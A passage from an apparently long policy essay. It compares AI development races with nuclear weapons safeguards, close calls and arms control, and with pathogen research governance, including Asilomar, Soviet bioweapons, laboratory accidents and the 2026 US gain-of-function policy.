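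An industry should also find it harder to win when its opponents are as well organised as it is. In the example of the five firms, suppose half of the rule's $2 billion benefit went to four insurance companies instead of to the public. Each insurer would gain $250 million, more than any of the five firms would lose, and would have a strong reason to fight for the rule.

Scattered citizens can also win if somebody finds it worthwhile to organise them. A campaign group or an ambitious politician can read and lobby on behalf of millions of people, which is easier after a disaster, when voters are paying attention. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank reforms, which imposed costly rules on banks to make them safer. But Peltzman's example shows the limits of such a victory, because the cost of the rules drove many smaller banks out of business, while larger ones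 could bear it more easily.

### Whether rivals can agree

Competitors can also try to change the race by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, as Armstrong and colleagues suggested. In their model, if hostility (e) falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the lead stays at 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 1 and the danger disappears.

An agreement to take full precautions would also leave both teams better off, but the follower would be tempted to break it. It could win the race by cutting its safety to just below 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to about 0.8. The agreement will hold only if the expected penalty for cheating is more than 0.3, so somebody must be able to detect cheating and punish it.

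Violations of a pause would be difficult to detect. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that training an AI model is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer who secretly carried on while others paused could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but warns that the systems and trust behind them took decades to build.

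Evaluators inside companies could help with detection. They would mainly report on precautions, and a team that can see its rival being careful has less reason to fear a broken promise. The danger the model attributes to information comes from teams knowing about each other's capability, so it isn't an argument against evaluators. Still, evaluators can only report on companies that let them in.

US competition law is another obstacle to caution. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint safety testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that companies may avoid them for fear of an antitrust case. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) warned that the same laws might prevent it. Antitrust law exists partly because companies that agree to compete less usually do so at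 their customers' expense. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could save lives, protect profits, or both, and a court may struggle to tell which.

A government could get around this by supervising the agreement or imposing the same limits by law. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with outside audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors. But such a law would have to pass through the political process Stigler described, and the companies it regulates would be among the best-informed participants.

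Competition may sometimes spread caution by itself. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this account. But letting evaluators in takes a company little time, and neither example shows that rivals will copy a precaution that delays them by months.

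## Nuclear weapons: good control or good luck

The United States and the Soviet Union competed in a nuclear arms race for four decades, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Sinick counted this in the optimists' favour. But the outcome alone does not show whether governments built adequate safeguards or were lucky.

### The main safeguards

Nuclear safeguards must ensure that a weapon never goes off without a proper order but is always ready to go off with one, even when an enemy attack is minutes away. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* reports the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's finding that measures to speed up deliberate use competed with measures to prevent accidental or unauthorised use, especially in a crisis.

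Code locks keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the 1960s so that soldiers who had a weapon could not set it off by themselves.

A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to launch one alone. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys together. But in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force sent two fighters to escort home a spy plane that had strayed over the Soviet Union. Each fighter carried nuclear missiles that its only pilot could have fired by pressing a few buttons. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study published by the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the case.

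Warning systems use independent sensors so that officers can check an alarm before acting on it. Satellites look for missile launches, and ground radars track the missiles in flight. A fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

Hotlines let leaders ask each other what is going on. Moscow and Washington set one up in 1963. But a hotline only helps if somebody answers. According to Lewis and colleagues, US officials failed to get through on a hotline to China in 1999, after US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with a US spy plane.

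The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers which countries may have nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty provides for inspections to check the first promise but not the second. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's uranium and plutonium with its records to see whether any is missing.

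### Two theories of accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two competing theories of dangerous technology on the US nuclear arsenal.

Normal accident theory comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied nuclear power plants and other hazardous systems. Parts fail in every system, but Perrow thought two features determine whether a small failure can grow into a disaster. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department can last months without hurting another. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, Perrow argued, some combination of small failures will eventually defeat all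 its safeguards. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, however rare they are.

High-reliability theorists think that good organisation can prevent these accidents. Leaders have to put safety first, back up unreliable parts with duplicates, let people on the spot respond to surprises, and train constantly. Sagan laid out what each side expected:

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
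|---|---|---|
| Is safety the first goal? | It can be | It competes with other goals |
| Do backups make a system safer? | Yes | Often not, because they add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Can training prepare people? | Yes | Not for accidents that nobody has imagined |
| Do organisations learn from mistakes? | Yes, by trial and error | Poorly, because people deny blame and misreport events |

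A numerical example illustrates the disagreement about backups. Suppose a bomb has four safety devices, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a plane crash. If they fail independently, all four will fail in one crash out of 10,000. But if one crash in 100 starts a fire that ruins every device, the chance that all four fail is slightly more than 1 in 100. Adding a fifth device that the same fire could ruin would hardly help.

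In 1961 a B-52 bomber dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Borrie reports that one began its detonation sequence and that every safety device failed except a single low-voltage switch.

The US arsenal was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have had as much money, discipline and attention from leaders. Sagan still found many serious incidents, and thought he had probably uncovered only a small part of the total. According to Borrie, Sagan concluded that the US system had all the features of Perrow's accident-prone organisation. Some incidents involved drunkenness, drug abuse or mental illness among people who worked with the weapons.

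Safety also competed with other goals. In the 1970s the Air Force resisted adding safety devices to its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. The United States kept its ageing Titan missiles in service longer than was safe, to use as bargaining chips in talks with the Soviet Union. In September 1980 a technician at a Titan silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that pierced the missile's skin and caused a fuel leak. The missile later exploded, but its warhead did not detonate.

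However, Sagan found no case of a nuclear weapon exploding without orders, and high-reliability theorists can cite that in support of their view. Perrow gave no date by which a disaster must happen, so even a long record without one could not prove him wrong.

A single incident can support both theories. On 9 November 1979, test data for an exercise got into the live warning system of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and its computers showed a Soviet missile attack. Officers checked their radars and saw that the alarm was false. High-reliability theorists recommend both exercises and independent sensors, and in this incident an exercise caused the false alarm that independent sensors exposed.

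Less than seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused a second alarm. At 2:26 a.m., General William Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and said that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telling the president when Odom called again to say that no other warning system had detected anything.

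### Thirteen close calls

Lewis and colleagues searched declassified documents, testimony and interviews for cases in which leaders or officers contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They found 13 between 1962 and 2002. They left out accidents such as Goldsboro. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought calculated moves on both sides had driven it.

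Some of the 13 cases came much closer to nuclear use than others, and not all were narrow escapes from nuclear war. In 1973, during a war with Egypt and Syria, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Meir used her authority as intended, which makes this case less serious than a false report of 2,200 missiles.

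The study's best-known finding is that individuals, "often in disobedience of protocol," prevented nuclear use on several occasions. One of these people was Gervase Cowell, who ran the British intelligence station in Moscow. In November 1962 he received a coded telephone signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. The code belonged to Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States. Cowell guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and learned the code, so he did not alert London as protocol required. Penkovsky's American handler also received the signal and followed protocol by passing it on, but this did not lead to war either. The handler's superiors made further checks, which resulted in the expulsion of a US diplomat.

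The most famous refusal broke no rules. In October 1962 the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba. Washington had told Moscow about the charges, but nobody had told the submarine crews. By another officer's account, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought that war might have started and wanted to fire back. B-59 carried nuclear torpedoes, and Vasili Arkhipov persuaded him to wait for orders. Three senior officers had to agree to a nuclear launch on B-59, and this safeguard allowed Arkhipov to block one by refusing.

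The rule was weaker on the other three submarines in the group, where only the captain and the political officer had to agree. A second person can increase the pressure to fire as well as reduce it. One of those three captains ordered his torpedoes readied mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for hesitating.

### The officer who doubted his screen

On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded. The satellites had apparently detected five incoming American missiles, and the system kept confirming the report. Petrov's instructions were to inform his superiors at once. They would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

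Petrov doubted the warning because Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not find the missiles' trails. He reported it as a false alarm and then had to wait 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflected from the Earth had caused the satellite's error.

It is hard to say how much depended on Petrov. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion. General Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, said that false alarms were frequent, so senior officers may have learned to distrust them. But Petrov doubted the alarm partly because it showed so few missiles. If his screen had shown 2,200, as the American system did in 1980, he would not have had that reason to doubt it.

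### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO forces rehearsed a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in an exercise called Able Archer 83, moving through the alert levels to the highest one. Historians still dispute how close the exercise came to causing a war.

The exercise came at a tense moment. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that NATO might use them in a surprise attack. KGB agents abroad were already looking for signs of one under Operation RYAN. Soviet military planners also worried that NATO would disguise an attack as an exercise.

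Much of what NATO did that autumn resembled the signs the agents were looking for. In an earlier exercise, 170 flights had brought 19,000 US soldiers to Europe under radio silence. NATO commands moved to their wartime headquarters, and staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Reagan did not take part because his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had worried about how Moscow would see such a realistic drill.

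Moscow did react. KGB headquarters wrongly told its London office that US bases had gone on alert. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their own alert level, and the chief of the Soviet General Staff seems to have moved to a wartime bunker several days before the exercise began.

A former chief historian of the CIA thought that only warnings from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, had kept the situation from escalating. Intelligence staff at the British Ministry of Defence concluded that the Russians had responded "in an unprecedented way." But a 1984 intelligence estimate found that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. General Andrian Danilevich of the Soviet General Staff said that nobody there had believed an attack was coming.

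None of these witnesses is ideal. Western governments had a reason to play down the danger, because they wanted their allies to keep accepting American missiles. Danilevich could speak for the General Staff but not for the political leaders. Some historians think that Soviet intelligence officers held back the most alarming reports. Documents on how the Soviet leadership reacted might settle the matter, but they were still secret when Lewis and colleagues wrote.

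If the sceptics are right, Able Archer was much less dangerous than its reputation suggests. Even so, NATO learned how Moscow had interpreted the exercise largely through one well-placed spy, Oleg Gordievsky, and governments cannot count on having such a source in every rival's intelligence service.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

The record since 1945 puts an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the chance of nuclear use in war is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of 81 years without any is (1 − p)^81. Statisticians often rule out values of p that would have made a record this clean less than 5% likely. Solving

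(1 − p)^81 = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3.6%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of years, which gives 3/81, or about 3.7%.

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any yearly chance from zero to about 3.7%. At the top of that range, nuclear use within the next fifty years would be about 85% likely. We cannot tell from this record whether the risk is that high or far lower.

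The assumption of a constant risk is certainly wrong. The upper limit still applies to the average over the whole period, but the risk at some times could have been much higher. Suppose the world went through three crises, each with a 50% chance of nuclear war, and faced no risk at any other time. The average would be less than 2% a year, but the world would have had only a one in eight chance of avoiding nuclear war in all three. A past average also does not apply to the future if the number of nuclear powers or the quality of their warning systems changes.

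Researchers have tried to narrow the range by other methods. Simon Beard, who studies human extinction at the University of Cambridge, collected four estimates:

- Martin Hellman put the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban one leads to nuclear war at 0.02% to 0.5%.
- Anthony Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%.
- Carl Lundgren estimated that the world had faced a yearly chance of more than 1% over 66 years.
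- A survey of experts gave a yearly chance of about 0.05% for a nuclear war that could cause human extinction.

These figures measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The top of Barrett's range is hard to believe as a long-run average, since a constant 7% would give only a 0.3% chance of 81 years without nuclear war. Beard concluded that the yearly chance of nuclear war is probably around 0.1% and could be considerably higher. At 0.1% a year, the chance over fifty years would be about 5%, which is hard to call acceptable for a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

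Officials have sometimes accepted surprisingly high risks. Lewis and colleagues recount that in 1955 a US Army office proposed acceptable yearly chances of an accidental nuclear explosion inside the United States: 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for a smaller atomic bomb. At a rate of 1 in 125, the chance of at least one such explosion in fifty years is about 33%.

### Do near misses show that safeguards work?

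Supporters of nuclear deterrence can find the near misses reassuring. Errors are bound to happen, and safeguards come in layers so that one can catch what another misses. In this view, the horror of nuclear war also makes governments unusually careful. Even Beard, who finds the risk worrying, notes that calm judgment tends to prevail and that each step towards war is unlikely to lead to the next.

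This reply is convincing for the mistakes of 1979 and 1980, which designed checks caught, and for B-59, where the three-officer rule worked. It is less convincing for Petrov, whose instructions were to pass the alarm on, and least convincing for Goldsboro, where only one safety device was left.

The risk of accidental war has probably fallen since the Cold War. The world had two-thirds fewer nuclear warheads in 2013 than in 1986. India keeps its warheads separate from its missiles, and Pakistan reportedly does the same, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. But Pakistan has also introduced short-range nuclear missiles for use against an Indian invasion. And any country that starts relying on early warning to launch its weapons adds another system that can raise a false alarm.

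Recent lapses give reason to doubt that organisations have learned enough. In August 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. The missiles were missing for 36 hours. Three separate groups should have checked what they carried, but none did. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, later visited the base to lecture its staff on responsibility. In 2013 Minot received a "D" for safety, and the Air Force stripped 17 officers there of their authority to launch missiles. Nobody came close to using a nuclear weapon in these incidents, but having three checks adds very little protection when the people responsible for them share the same bad habits.

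Secrecy is the other reason for caution. Of the 13 close calls, five involve only the Soviet Union or Russia, three only the United States, and one both of them. One involves Britain, one involves Israel, and two involve both India and Pakistan. None involve China, France or North Korea, perhaps only because their governments disclose less. Petrov's alarm stayed secret for years. In 2009, a British and a French submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, and the French defence ministry first said that its vessel had probably hit a container.

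Secret records may also hide successes, such as false alarms that officers dismissed within seconds. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often safeguards fail. Sagan thought people who claim nuclear weapons can be managed safely for ever should have to prove it. That seems fair, since governments hold the evidence and could release more of it.

### How few countries have the bomb

Governments have done better at limiting who has nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union.

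The NPT deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Kennedy was warning people so that they would act, and a warning of that kind can prevent what it predicts. Many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one, or relied on American protection. The treaty also failed to stop the most determined governments. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make without large facilities that inspectors can look for.

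Few countries have nuclear weapons, but some of them may not have their weapons under control. In 1999 Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil, in Kashmir, partly because their commanders assumed Pakistan's new nuclear arsenal would let them act more boldly. US President Bill Clinton persuaded Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw. Sharif later said he learned from Clinton that his army had moved nuclear warheads. Pervez Musharraf, then head of the army, insisted that Sharif had known all about the incursion. If Sharif's account of the warheads is right, Pakistan's elected leader did not control its nuclear weapons during a war with another nuclear power.

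### Arms control in 2026

Agreements between the largest nuclear powers weakened further in 2026. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

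The treaty had been failing for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia halted the required data exchanges in 2023, although both governments said they still respected the limits, as Fox News reports in *No limits, no inspections*.

President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. US officials argued that a treaty with Russia alone made little sense while China was expanding its arsenal and Russia had many short-range weapons that New START did not cover. The two governments agreed to restore high-level military contact, which had been suspended since 2021. But talks on a new treaty had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started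 'Yesterday'*).

China has refused to accept limits, pointing out that its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the US stockpile and 4,400 in Russia's. The Polish defence site Portal Obronny argues in *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* that secrecy matters to China even more than numbers. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces have to survive an attack, and inspections would help an enemy find them. If that is right, a more generous offer from Washington will not be enough to change China's mind.

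The NPT is also under strain, though it remains in force. In May 2026 its review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this mainly to a dispute over whether to say that Iran had broken its obligations. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime."

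On 19 November Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the same three countries, with Britain and France, had used the same words in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022).

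Some practical safeguards have outlived New START. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages, according to *From declaration to feasibility* by the European Council on Foreign Relations. On 11 September 2001, US officials used their centre to reassure the Kremlin that American forces were not preparing to attack Russia. China has no launch-notification agreement with the United States, but it gave notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

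These measures can prevent a false alarm if the message reaches radar crews, though they do not limit arsenals. In December 1994 Norway informed Russia and other neighbours by letter that it would soon launch a research rocket. The letter apparently never reached the Russian radar crew. When the rocket went up on 25 January 1995, the warning system identified it as a nuclear missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. He and his top general followed the rocket's path for several minutes before they could tell that it would not land in Russia.

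## Pathogens and cyberweapons: losing hold of what can be copied

Unlike enriched uranium, viruses and bacteria copy themselves, and cyberweapons, like AI models, are files that a thief can copy. A thief can take a little from a vial or copy a file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. This makes it easy to lose control over who has these things, and very hard to regain it.

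### The pause at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. No law required researchers to comply, but as far as anyone knows they did.

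In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976.

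The guidelines still apply, but only as a condition of funding. According to an NIH table of rule changes (2026), they cover recombinant DNA work at institutions that NIH supports, so a company that takes no NIH money doesn't have to follow them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, which would also be a condition of funding.

Admirers regard Asilomar as a model of self-government. Scientists gave up months of work in a fast-moving field before anyone had been hurt, and NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as evidence of safety built up. Critics think the scientists were protecting their independence. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers had narrowed the debate to laboratory safety, which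 biologists could settle among themselves, and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to private companies. Scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

Both accounts can be true, since a group may take real precautions partly to keep lawmakers away. Outsiders could have taken part without stopping the science. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research at Harvard and asked a panel of ordinary residents to study it. The residents recommended letting it go ahead with slightly stricter rules.

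Asilomar is weak evidence that scientists would restrain themselves when they have a lot to lose by it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the biotechnology industry barely existed, and the pause was short. The experiments also turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so the precautions never had to contain the disaster they were designed for.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

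The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

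An accident had given them a strong hint ten years earlier. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk at the time, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

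Meselson then went to Sverdlovsk with a team to investigate. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, a match that bad meat would not explain.

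Soviet leaders decided who had these weapons and what they were for, and kept most of the programme secret for about 15 years. They had a great deal of control but poor safeguards, and their own citizens died. They also lied about the source, which kept local doctors from knowing what they were treating.

Inspections might have exposed the programme, but they could have missed it, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. When the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, it argued that the system would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit its biological facilities, but it never opened its military laboratories to them.

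### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Genetic tests led the FBI to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. The bureau concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher who was responsible for the flask, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

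The case against him never went to trial. At the FBI's request, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the science and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove that they had. The committee did not assess the other evidence the FBI relied on, such as the unusual hours Ivins had spent in the laboratory at night.

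If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted employee of a programme meant to protect Americans from anthrax. Locks and guards could not have kept him out, because his job gave him access. The government tightened background checks after the attacks, but it also spent far more on biodefence, which gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

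### Counting laboratory accidents

Attacks like this are rare, but laboratory infections happen regularly. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) searched journals, databases and online sources and found 94 reports of infections in 309 people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of whom died. One type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, including 109 in a single US outbreak. Mistakes in procedure, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, accounted for 69% of the cases.

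The review also counted 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got out of its containment by accident. In 12 of them it reached the world outside the laboratory. These are some of the 16:

| Place and date | What got out | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, 2003–2004 | SARS virus | 13 infections |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth disease virus | Contaminated farms nearby |
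| Bethesda, United States, 2014 | Forgotten vials of smallpox virus | No infections |
| Dugway, United States, 2015 | Live anthrax in shipments | No infections |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | *Brucella* bacteria | 10,528 infections |

The Lanzhou leak began at a vaccine factory that had used expired disinfectant. It infected more than 30 times as many people as all the laboratory infections in the review put together.

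These totals are minimums because they include only publicly reported accidents. They come from reports in English, Chinese and German, and leave out people who were exposed but not infected. Some infections may also be missed because the person doesn't connect them to the laboratory, as when a technician who catches *Salmonella* at work blames a restaurant. The eight deaths include only people infected in laboratories, so they leave out the mother of an infected student, who died as a result of the SARS escape in Beijing.

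The United States had 238 of the 309 infections, and China had 11. American laboratories may have more accidents, or they may report more of them. US institutions with NIH funding must report significant accidents involving recombinant DNA to NIH within thirty days, and the public can request the reports. A country without such a rule can look safer because fewer of its accidents are reported.

The review cannot give an accident rate either, because an unknown fraction of accidents goes unreported and researchers have no figure for the total amount of laboratory work. An American study published in 1951 came closer by surveying about 5,000 laboratories instead of waiting for reports. It found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues note that reported accidents seem to have become less frequent since those early studies, but warn that their own data might be only "the tip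 of the iceberg."

Serious cases are more likely to be published than mild ones, so the review misses many infections. About 2.6% of the infected people in it died, but the share among all laboratory infections is probably lower.

An average would be a poor guide to the worst case anyway. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s came back and spread around the world. Flu viruses normally mutate every year, but this one had hardly changed, so many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, that one event did far more harm than every accident in the review. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, so neither side can count it as evidence.

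### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, scientists give pathogens new abilities in order to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic or to help design vaccines. This research became controversial in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka produced versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets.

The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on this work. In October 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, after government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found the forgotten smallpox vials that summer. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had experts review the riskiest proposals instead. Broader rules published in 2024 were due to start in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*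 (2025). That same month President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and write a new policy.

The result is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that aims at any of these seven outcomes, achieves one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful:

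- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating one that has died out.

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

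Research that only "could potentially" have one of these outcomes can still receive money once a new independent panel confirms that it is not in the banned category. Scientists classify their own proposals, and funding agencies check the classifications. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said carried no such risk. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

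Earlier rules depended largely on lists of dangerous pathogens. The new policy covers any pathogen, so scientists cannot avoid it by working with an unlisted one. But they will find it harder to tell what is allowed. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test drugs on the animals. That changes which species the virus infects, but whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences" is a matter of judgment.

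### What the policy doesn't reach

The ban applies only to federal money. A university that receives federal life sciences funds has to report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop the work. Institutions without federal funding face no direct obligation, although ignoring the policy may cost them future grants. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take "additional statutory action," meaning a law passed by Congress. The 1976 guidelines did not cover private laboratories either, and Congress has not closed that gap in the half century since.

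Purely computational work is exempt too, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A scientist may therefore design a dangerous microbe on a computer, but the rules apply as soon as a funding proposal includes plans to make it.

Scientists disagree about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter controls, thought agencies could make it anything from "too permissive to too restrictive," according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believed it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Other experts said in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less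 prepared for outbreaks.

The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), writing for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virology, welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He praised the case-by-case review of doubtful projects because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, also considers the rules an improvement. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes them as a "single, clear standard" that does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

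Much depends on the detailed guidance that agencies had to issue within 120 days, by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a list of new research rules, included no such guidance from NIH a week after the deadline. That suggests NIH was late, but it doesn't show what other agencies did. The policy is inconsistent about the deadline, because another passage gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, used the shorter deadline.

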